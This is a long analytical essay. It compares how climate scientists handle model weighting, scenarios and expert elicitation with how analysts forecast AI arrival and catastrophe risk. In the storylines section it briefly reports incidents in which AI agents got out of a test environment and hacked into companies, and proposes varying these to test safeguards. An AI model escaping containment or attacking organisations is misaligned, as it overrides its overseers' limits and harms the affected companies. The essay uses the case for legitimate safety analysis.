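In the sixth round of CMIP, 18% of the models had a climate sensitivity above 5 °C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous round, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022). The IPCC put the chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C at roughly 5%. Treating the share of models as a probability would give a figure more than three times the IPCC's.

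The most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age had trouble with that too, which gave scientists a reason to treat the models unequally. Until then the IPCC had mostly practised "model democracy", in which every model counts the same. Its 2021 report used three studies that weighted the models by how well they matched observed warming, and combined the results with a simpler climate model tuned to the assessed range of sensitivity. Depending on the scenario, this lowered projected temperatures in 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7 °C compared with the plain average, or 15% to 29% of the further warming.

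The Carbon Brief article suggests a shortcut for researchers: drop every model with a transient climate response outside 1.4 to 2.2 °C. This discards 40% of the models and comes close to reproducing the IPCC's figures. It works because the warming already observed is strongly correlated with the transient response, which governs much of the warming this century. However, a model that warms too fast may still simulate other things well, and the outlook for drought in the North American southwest hardly depends on sensitivity. The article favors keeping the hot models for studying low-probability risks.

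Another solution keeps every model but compares their projections at a given level of warming, such as 2 °C, rather than in a given year, such as 2100. A hot model may reach 2 °C decades too early and still give a reasonable picture of rainfall at that temperature. Researchers can then estimate how bad a given level of warming would be separately from when it will arrive.

### Scenarios without probabilities

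Researchers can't use observations to screen emissions scenarios in the same way, because the scenarios depend on decisions people have yet to make. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios and declined to say which were more probable. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that readers would then assign their own probabilities, and would do it worse than the experts. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities borrowed from the natural sciences do not suit societies, whose members can decide to change their behavior.

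Whether scenarios should be given probabilities depends partly on who will use them. A coastal town has almost no influence on world emissions, so it can treat them much like the weather, and it needs a rough idea of the odds to decide whether to build a sea wall. Governments negotiating a climate treaty, however, are choosing between the scenarios, so telling them that high emissions have a 30% probability amounts to predicting whether they will succeed.

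The history of the highest scenario, RCP8.5, suggests that Schneider's worry was justified. The number is the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap in the scenario by 2100. Its designers picked it from the upper end of published scenarios without climate policy, and it assumed about a fivefold increase in coal use over the century. Many researchers later called it "business as usual", as if it were the default outcome. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that this label was misleading. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario the same year because it had closely matched total emissions since 2005. That is fairly weak evidence, since the scenarios hardly differ in their first 15 years.

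In the scenario set that Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed for CMIP's seventh round, the highest emissions are well below the old maximum. The researchers judged that emissions that high have become implausible because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have grown more slowly. The new scenarios still have no assigned probabilities, although calling a scenario "implausible" is close to assigning it a low probability.

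### Worst cases and storylines

Researchers also disagree about how much attention the worst outcomes deserve. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, called for explicit research into whether climate change could cause societal collapse or human extinction, and complained that recent IPCC reports concentrate on warming below 2 °C. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study such outcomes. But they thought that the IPCC and public debate already overemphasised catastrophe, and gave RCP8.5 as an example. They also warned that exaggerating the likelihood of calamity has done harm in the past. In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues maintained that catastrophic climate risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study".

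The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of research. A study of crop yields under RCP8.5 assumes extreme emissions, but it does not examine how failed harvests might bring down a government. There can be too many studies that assume extreme emissions and too few that examine political consequences like these.

Retiring RCP8.5 does not remove the worst case. Warming the planet by 5 °C in the long run takes about 890 parts per million of carbon dioxide if climate sensitivity is 3 °C, but only 560 parts per million if it is 5 °C.

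Storylines let researchers study such cases without first agreeing on their probability. A storyline is one physically consistent course of events, worked out in detail. Katzav and colleagues describe how researchers might combine an emissions scenario with a climate sensitivity beyond the range of current models, then use a detailed weather model to simulate a storm in that climate. Other researchers simulate a past flood again in warmer air. A city can use the result to learn which pumping station would fail first, even if nobody knows how probable the flood is.

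Adding detail to a storyline makes it more persuasive but less probable. If a storyline has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. Because a persuasive storyline can be this unlikely, storylines are a poor way to estimate risk, though they are useful for finding weak points.

Analysts could use storylines for AI in the same way. They could take one of the incidents in which agents from OpenAI or Anthropic got out of a test environment and hacked into companies, and change one condition at a time. They might make the agent more capable, replace the company with a hospital, or assume that the staff noticed a day later. If the same safeguard stops the incident in most versions, it deserves more testing.

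*AI 2027*, a month-by-month account that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known story of this type about AI. Readers have tended to mistake its scenario for a central forecast, as they have with RCP8.5. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for the decisive advances, but their median dates were later.

### Arrival dates for advanced AI

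Growiec and Prettner list expected arrival dates for transformative AI, including one from *AI 2027*. They define transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. The table adds two newer estimates from the LEAP expert panel, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate forecasting records.

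| Estimate | Year |
|---|---|
| An essay (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025) | 2027 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website (April 2026) | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's "direct approach" model (2024) | 2033 |
| The "bio anchors" model (2022) | 2040 |
| Survey of AI researchers (2024) | 2047 |
| LEAP superforecasters (spring 2026) | 2047 |
| LEAP experts (spring 2026) | 2050 |

Four of the eight estimates fall before 2035. This doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that such AI will arrive by then, for much the same reasons as with climate models. The estimates aren't independent, since anyone who forecasts on Metaculus can read the other estimates, and both formal models extrapolate the growth of computing power. All eight could also omit the same obstacle, such as a war that cuts off the supply of advanced chips.

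The dates refer to different events. LEAP asked when most of its panel would agree that AI can outperform a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. This excludes plumbing and nursing. Small changes in wording can matter more than anything in the table. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, notes that a survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 when it asked about "tasks" and 2116, 69 years later, when it asked about "occupations".

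Each date is also only the central estimate from a wider distribution. The median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. That 26-year range is wider than the range of dates in the table, so the spread between central estimates understates the uncertainty. LEAP's dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Allowing for the other 20% moves the date by which arrival has a 50% chance from 2050 to about 2057.

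The table can support a claim about what is possible. Informed people using different methods consider arrival around 2030 and around 2050 both realistic, so a policy that works in only one of those cases is a gamble. Arrival could also come before the first date in the table or after the last.

It might be possible to reweight the estimates, as climate scientists did with the hot models. Those models overestimated warming, whereas AI experts seem to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end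 of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before that survey closed.

This is a reason to give the later dates less weight, but nobody can say how much less. Physics connects observed warming to future warming, but no theory connects a programming score to the year in which AI can do everyone's job. Someone who predicts the score correctly may still be wrong about the year.

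### Averaging models of AI risk

Jackson and colleagues recommend an ensemble for AI risk, citing climate science as a precedent. Analysts would keep several risk models with different structures and average their results, perhaps by a method from weather forecasting that gives more weight to models with a better record.

Weather forecasting is a much better precedent for weighting models than climate science, though AI doesn't resemble either very closely. Forecasters can weight weather models because they find out the next day which ones were right, but models of AI catastrophe have no such record. Jackson and colleagues add that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence. It should do so only to the extent that the assumptions actually differ, and experience with CMIP suggests that they often differ less than they appear to.

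Averaging can also give the wrong answer if the models cover different dangers. Suppose one model estimates a 2% risk from misuse and another estimates a 3% risk from loss of control. The average is 2.5%, but if the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one is 4.9%. Jackson and colleagues report a concern that many current methods give only a lower bound because they cover a small part of what could go wrong. If so, averaging the results of those methods also gives only a lower bound.

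Their idea of comparing rankings is more promising, because a ranking may be all a regulator needs. Two models' estimates of the expected damage from cyberattacks might differ fiftyfold, yet both models might rank the same safeguard above another for the damage it would prevent.

### LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute used scenarios in Wave 9 of the LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years. Panel members answered once for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow and once for a world in which it is rapid. In the slow world, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

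| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about twelve up to 2030 and by five over the longer periods. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt.

The panel also gave probabilities for a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert put this at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share was about 30%, and since the risk from AI was 2%, the total would be nearly 7%. Other dangers therefore come to about 5% in both scenarios, and almost all of the difference between the scenarios is due to AI. These calculations are only approximate, because the median of a ratio is not the ratio of two medians. Experts who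 gave AI a large share thought it would be involved in almost any disaster, while those who gave it a small share thought the other dangers were substantial on their own.

The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of the smaller event, which kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts gave 62%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if the event does happen, there is a one in four chance it will happen by 2031 and an even chance it will happen by 2035.

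The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

Experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order did not count as restricting a first release because Anthropic had already released both models.

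### Weighting the scenarios

To turn 2% and 10% into one overall risk, we need to know how probable each scenario is. There is also a moderate scenario in between, for which the Wave 9 results give no catastrophe forecast. If s, m and r are the weights on slow, moderate and rapid progress, and x is the risk with moderate progress, the overall risk by 2100 is

2% × s + x × m + 10% × r.

Other surveys also provide weights. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists gave 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress. That leaves 39% for slow progress, to which AI experts gave 38% and superforecasters 45% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The experts in LEAP's first wave, in 2025, gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The last row of the table is an invented example of someone who is nearly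 sure that progress will be rapid.

| Weights (slow, moderate, rapid) | x = 2% | x = 4.5% | x = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (39, 47, 14) | 3.1% | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| LEAP's first wave (28, 49, 23) | 3.8% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Nearly sure of rapid progress (5, 15, 80) | 8.4% | 8.8% | 9.6% |

For the two surveys, the missing forecast for moderate progress matters more than the difference in weights. The highest value in the table is about three times the lowest, far less than the 250-fold gap between the concerned and skeptical forecasters.

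But this agreement comes largely from using medians, which hide the disagreement between experts. Suppose three experts put the weight on rapid progress at 10%, 25% and 70%, and the risk in that scenario at 1%, 10% and 40%. Multiplying the medians gives 2.5%. Multiplying each expert's own two numbers and then averaging gives 10.2%, because the expert who considers rapid progress most probable also considers it most dangerous. The sum above also combines estimates from different groups of people, so at best it shows how the total responds to the weights.

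The weights also have problems. Bouchard found that LEAP's first wave asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match, not how probable each scenario was. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, should answer 26%. The Institute corrected the wording of its report.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, and that offering nothing slower might have pushed the answers up. One of the report's authors replied that a world with less progress would still match the slow scenario best, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true.

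Events since then favour the second group, at least for software. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. By the end of 2026, the strongest agents were often finishing tasks of that length. The scenario also includes household robots, which may take longer. Still, the 39% weight on slow progress now looks too high, and lowering it would move the total towards the bottom of the table.

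### Can AI progress be separated from human choice?

Climate projections put human decisions in the scenario and physics in the model. LEAP's scenarios don't make this separation as cleanly, because the pace of AI progress results from decisions about investment and regulation that also affect how safe the resulting systems are. The difference between 2% and 10% may therefore not be due to pace.

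For example, suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. A careful world has a 90% chance of slow progress and a 1% risk of catastrophe. A careless one has a 90% chance of rapid progress and an 11% risk. In both, the risk doesn't depend on the pace. Someone who learned only that progress was slow would conclude that the world was probably careful, and would put the risk at 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. Someone who learned only that progress was rapid would put it at 10%. These match LEAP's figures, even though slowing AI down would not reduce the risk in this example.

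Members of the real panel did consider speed itself, since they wrote about having too little time to adapt. But the Forecasting Research Institute says the comparison only "partially" identifies the added risk from rapid progress, and the example shows why that qualification is needed.

The relationship between computing power and capability may be the closest thing to physics in AI. Companies choose how much computing power to buy, but not how much more capable an AI system becomes when they train it with ten times as much. An analyst could put spending and regulation into a scenario and that relationship into a model. The separation would be imperfect, because researchers keep changing the relationship by finding better algorithms.

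Analysts could also estimate the risk from AI at a given level of capability, whenever AI reaches it, just as climate scientists ask what happens at 2 °C of warming instead of in 2100. Climate scientists warn that the speed of warming sometimes matters as well as the level. The speed of AI progress probably matters a great deal, if the panel is right about the time needed to adapt.

A better survey would ask about each pace twice, once with strict safety rules and once without. In the careful and careless worlds above, the answers at either pace would be 1% with the rules and 11% without them, and a government would learn that the risk depended on the rules rather than the pace. A hospital planning for cyberattacks controls neither the pace nor the rules, so it would still want the weighted total.

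## Structured expert judgment

The LEAP survey reported its panel's median answer and gave every member the same weight. In structured expert judgment, the organisers ask experts for probabilities, score the experts on questions with known answers, and use the scores to weight their judgments. Roger Cooke set out the best-known version, often called the Classical Model, in a 1991 book. Researchers have since applied it to volcanoes, food-borne disease, nuclear accidents and melting ice sheets.

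### How Cooke's method works

Each expert answers two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the organisers want answered. The calibration questions come from the same field, and the organisers know the answers (or soon will) but the experts do not. In an early ice-sheet study, one calibration question was how much mass Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost on average in 2009–10. For every question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

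These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest. Suppose there are N calibration questions, and call the expected shares p₁ to p₄ and the actual shares s₁ to s₄. The mismatch is

M = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

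The accuracy score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were exactly right would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. Statisticians calculate it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that chance is an implausible explanation for the mismatch.

An expert could get a good accuracy score by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes an interval that covers every expert's answers and the true value, and adds 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this interval that the expert's four bins take up, the information score is

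p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

averaged over the questions. It is zero for someone who spreads the probability evenly over the whole interval.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if accuracy is below some cutoff. Analysts use these weights to average the experts' probability distributions. With a cutoff, experts who want the most weight do best in the long run by stating what they really believe. The theory does not determine the cutoff, so analysts often try several and keep the one whose weighted average scores best.

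Suppose two experts answer ten calibration questions and then estimate an unknown percentage. To simplify the arithmetic, assume their ranges are as informative on the calibration questions as on the unknown percentage.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Mismatch | 0.89 | 6.22 |
| Accuracy score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Estimate (5%, 50%, 95%) | 20, 40, 60 | 60, 70, 80 |
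| Information score | 0.56 | 1.16 |
| Product of the scores | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% |

Expert B's ranges are half as wide as Expert A's, but four of the ten true values fell outside them, and B's lower accuracy score outweighs the extra information from the narrower ranges. A gives a 5% chance that the percentage is above 60, and B gives 95%. With weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the pooled chance is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95%, or 23%, compared with 50% under equal weights. The pooled distribution has a median of 45 and a 90% range from 20 to 78.

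Small differences in the accuracy score mean little. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) point out that the highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83. In one of their examples, two experts give identical answers except for four medians, which one expert gets exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because exact hits count as falling in the lower middle bin.

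### Does weighting by performance help?

Experts are often bad at this task. Hanea and Nane collected the accuracy scores of 322 experts from studies before 2006, and 73% scored below 0.05, a common threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. Combined judgments did much better, with under 7% scoring below the threshold. In 63 studies with at least ten calibration questions, weighting experts by performance was clearly more accurate than weighting them equally in about half, clearly less accurate in 8%, and about the same in the rest.

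*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that comparisons of this kind favor the method in two ways. The performance measure was the same product of scores that the method uses to set weights, and the test questions were the same ones that had determined the weights.

Other studies deal with the second objection better than the first. Eggstaff and colleagues split the calibration questions from 62 studies in every possible way, using one part to set the weights and the other to test them. Performance weighting still did better, but performance was still measured by the product of scores. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) used prediction error instead. The median of the performance-weighted distribution improved predictions by 43% compared with averaging the experts' medians, and the median of the equally weighted distribution improved them by 29%.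 So most of the gain came from combining whole distributions, which doesn't require calibration questions.

All this evidence concerns quantities that somebody eventually measured. According to Hanea and Nane, the method's main assumption is that performance on the calibration questions predicts performance on the target questions. This assumption is at least reasonable for a melting ice sheet.

### The ice sheets

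Computer models of ice sheets leave out or approximate some of the processes that could make the ice sheets collapse. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues therefore asked 22 glaciologists for their judgments, 13 at a workshop in Washington and nine near London. Each answered 16 calibration questions, then estimated snowfall, surface melt and the flow of ice into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica at four dates up to 2300.

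The experts answered for two warming scenarios, in which the temperature levelled off in 2100 at either 2 °C or 5 °C above its preindustrial level. Their answers about ice therefore did not depend on their views on climate sensitivity and emissions.

Eight experts scored above the accuracy cutoff of 0.01, six from the American panel and two from the European one. About 40% of experts pass this test in comparable studies, according to an article by Cooke in Resources. A higher cutoff would have maximised the combined score but left only two experts, so Bamber and colleagues chose 0.01 to keep both panels represented. The eight experts' weights ranged from 3% to 30%, and together they were equivalent to about five equally weighted experts.

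| Ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2100 | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C of warming | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C of warming | 51 cm | 178 cm |

The 95th percentile for total sea-level rise at 5 °C was 238 cm, including the expansion of warmer seawater, melting glaciers and changes in water stored on land. Bamber and colleagues concluded that coastal planners should consider rises of more than 2 metres this century. The IPCC's 2013 report had given a likely range of 6 to 35 cm for the ice sheets under high emissions, and the top of the new study's comparable range was almost three times as high. The experts were also less certain than a similar panel had been six years earlier, because advances in ice-sheet science had revealed more ways for ice to be lost.

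The experts also judged how the processes were linked. For example, they estimated how likely surface melt would be to exceed its 95th percentile if the flow of Greenland's ice into the sea exceeded its own. For unrelated processes the probability is 5%, but some experts thought the link was strong. Allowing for such links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

The links mainly affect the tail. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) later analysed the 5 °C case and found that the links left the average almost unchanged and lowered the median from 48 to 44 cm, but raised the chance that the ice sheets alone would add more than 2 metres from 1% to 4.8%. A risk analyst who asks AI experts how likely each safeguard is to fail, but not how likely the second is to fail if the first has, could similarly underestimate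 the chance that both fail.

Large disagreements can remain after the calibration test. The two experts with the highest weights in the analysis expected average contributions of 79 cm and 43 cm.

### A dispute about averaging

In 2015, Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal criticised the earlier ice-sheet study, which Bamber and Aspinall had published in 2013. They wrote that its weights depended partly on how expert and confident the respondents said they were. They preferred a "consensus distribution", built by fitting a curve through all the experts' answers for each percentile. They said this took account of how far the experts agreed.

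Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* that the questionnaire had asked for self-ratings but the analysis never used them. They also argued that the curve-fitting in effect averaged the experts' percentiles rather than their distributions, which can produce far too narrow a range.

In the two-expert example, averaging the percentiles with equal weights gives 40, 55 and 70. This leaves a 5% chance of a value below 40 and a 5% chance of one above 70, although A thinks there is a 50% chance of a value below 40 and B thinks there is a 50% chance of one above 70. Averaging the distributions instead gives a 90% range of about 21 to 79, which includes values below 40 and above 70. The averaged percentiles failed the accuracy test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

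The reply is right about both the weights and the averaging. But the critics reasonably wanted to show how far the experts agreed, which a single pooled distribution hides. Experts on AI risk form two schools of thought with ranges that do not overlap. In such cases, the reply says, the organisers should go back and find out why, since the question might be ambiguous or the experts might have different knowledge.

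### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The method also needs a way to calibrate experts' judgments. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* notes that this is hard for poorly understood events that nobody has observed. An AI catastrophe is such an event, but researchers can at least score forecasters on nearer-term questions about AI.

The largest attempt to collect both kinds of forecast is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Over four stages of forecasting and debate, they answered questions about the next few years and the rest of the century, and earned rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. The two groups hardly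 converged. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

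| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

By contrast, experts and superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

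Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The Institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat trend extrapolation.

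The Institute also compared each person's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero.

### Why this weakens performance weighting

Performance weights can change an average only if the people with the highest weights hold different views from the rest. If n experts give estimates x, and their weights w add up to 1, then

weighted average − simple average = n × (covariance of w and x).

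If accuracy is uncorrelated with the estimates, weighting by accuracy leaves the average about the same but bases it on fewer people, so it depends more on who they happen to be. The tournament has so far not shown whether the 3% or the 0.38% estimate is more believable.

Scoring people only on AI provides less evidence than the number of questions suggests. The domain experts gave all four outcomes in the table a higher probability than the superforecasters did, by factors of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these factors to get odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But rapid AI progress made all four more likely, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Counted as a single outcome of average strength, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1.

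Cooke's accuracy score has the same weakness, because it assumes that the calibration questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) estimates that the 18 to 21 calibration questions in each of three social-science studies held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with correlated questions, the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts at a threshold that should reject 5%. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can hold more information than about 15 independent questions. Benchmark scores that all depend on the pace of AI progress could easily be that closely correlated.

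Compared with equal weights, even a strong preference for the experts would less than double the pooled risk. If we let 3% stand for the experts and 0.38% for the other group, equal weights give 1.7%, weights of 3 to 1 in the experts' favor give 2.3%, and weights of 65 to 1 give 3.0%.

Judging the probability of a catastrophe may also require different skills from those Cooke's method usually tests. Almost all applications of the method concern continuous quantities such as centimetres of sea level, whereas a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that people who do well at one type of question will do well at the other, and cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving percentiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities were linked. A track record on rare events would not help much either. If one forecaster gives 38 unrelated events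 a 1% chance each, another gives them 0.1%, and none of them happens, the result favours the second forecaster by only 1.4 to 1.

Nobody knows the right long-run answers, so the Institute could test only whether people with better short-run accuracy hold different long-run views, not whether their views are better. The near-zero correlations therefore do not show that short-run accuracy is useless as a guide to long-run judgment. If the best estimate of some risk is 5%, all the accurate forecasters say 5%, and half of the others say 1% and half say 9%, then the correlation between accuracy and forecast is zero. Weighting by accuracy also leaves the average at 5%, even though each accurate forecaster gave a better estimate than any of the others.

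Noise could also hide a real correlation between skill and views on risk. With only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, measured accuracy is a rough guide to skill. If measured accuracy correlates with true skill at 0.4, and true skill correlates with views on risk at 0.3, the tournament would show a correlation of about 0.12. With 169 people, that is roughly one and a half standard errors from zero. The questions that resolve in 2030 will provide a better test.

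### Asking about one step at a time

Another approach is to ask experts about smaller events that they know more about. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published a way of doing this in December 2025 and tried it out on cyberattacks. They start with a specific scenario, such as a criminal group holding a small company's data to ransom, and divide the risk into

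number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

They then break the chance of success into steps. The attackers must get in, run their own code, gain administrator rights, collect valuable files and so on. Past incidents provide a baseline for each step without AI. In one scenario, the best estimates were 50% for running code, 70% for gaining administrator rights and 90% for collecting the files, each assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. Together, these three steps have about a 32% chance of success.

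Next, the experts estimate how AI would change each number. The researchers choose a benchmark with tasks of increasing difficulty and pick about five of them. For each task, they ask how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a given step if it used an AI that could reliably do that task but nothing harder. The researchers can join the answers into a curve and use a new model's benchmark score to estimate its risk without another round of questions. The experts are told what the AI can do, just as the glaciologists were told how warm the world would be, so they don't have to predict how fast AI will improve.

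The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and then answer again in private. For each number, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every step from that expert's ranges, and calculates the result. Using only one expert's answers in each run avoids the artificial mixtures of optimism and pessimism that distorted *'Dissolving' AI Risk*.

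Asking experts for one overall number is much quicker than the stepwise method, in which one scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. A single question also lets experts allow for routes to disaster that they could not list, which a chain of steps leaves out. Small errors also multiply along a chain.

Splitting a risk into steps is useful because people can check each step. When two experts disagree about whether an overall risk is 20% or 0.1%, neither can point to much that would change the other's mind. When they disagree about whether attackers can get past a small company's antivirus software, security firms have relevant records. Murray and colleagues tested their review process by changing three of twelve estimates, along with the reasons for them, and sending the set to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three altered estimates. This result is mildly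 encouraging, but the test used only one expert, who knew that some values might be false.

Steps like these also happen often enough to provide calibration questions. An organiser could ask experts what share of attempts will get past a given defence next year, then weight the experts by how accurate their forecasts were. Murray and colleagues give experts training exercises but weight them all equally. Performance weights would make most sense for the early links of the chain and least for the last one, where harm grows to the scale of a civilization and there are no records.

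The method's ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome rather than the spread of outcomes. Murray and colleagues therefore warn that it probably underestimates fat-tailed risks, and they recommend modelling those separately. They expect the method to work for loss of control too, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks so far. Loss of control also has no baseline without AI.

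Murray and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with a language model that played five security specialists. This costs little, and the model's answers closely followed those of one of two human groups. But the five simulated specialists share nearly all their knowledge because one model produces them all. If their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, together they provide about as much information as 1.2 independent experts.

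### Who is on the panel

Bamber and colleagues chose glaciologists who had published on ice sheets in the previous five years or so. They tried to balance age, gender and specialism, and to avoid taking several people from one research group. Nine invitees did not attend, five of them by choice. In an older study of nuclear accidents, the European authorities had two teams recruit separate panels, and the results agreed closely.

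Selecting experts is harder for AI because people disagree about who they are. Those who think AI could be catastrophic are more likely to make a career of studying the danger, and those who build it have money at stake. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought concerned and skeptical forecasters together, everyone in the concerned group was an expert in the field, and the skeptics were mainly superforecasters. The table shows what a panel of ten would conclude if each member gave either the concerned group's estimate of 20% or the skeptics' estimate of 0.12%.

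| Panel | Average of the probabilities | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 concerned, 8 skeptical | 4.1% | 0.35% |
| 5 concerned, 5 skeptical | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 8 concerned, 2 skeptical | 16% | 7.9% |

In the table, the choice of which experts to invite changes the average fourfold and the geometric mean more than twentyfold. An inexpensive test for AI would be to have two teams with different sympathies recruit separate panels. If their results differed as much as those in the table, that would show that the estimate mostly reflected who was asked.

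### Shared information and pooling rules

Ten experts who have all read the same three papers provide less evidence than ten with independent sources. Suppose two experts both start out thinking an event has a 10% chance, and each studies it and arrives at 30%. If both relied on the same report, the combined estimate should stay at 30%. If each found independent evidence, it should be about 62%, because each piece multiplies the odds by about 3.9. Averaging the two estimates gives 30% in both cases, so the organisers have to ask experts what their estimates are based on.

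The glaciologists discussed the target questions before answering in private, which removed some misunderstandings. Two experts still misread a definition or a baseline, and the organisers had to leave out their affected answers. Discussion also makes experts' errors less independent, because they have heard one another's reasons. Organisers who keep the first, private answers can see how far the discussion moved people.

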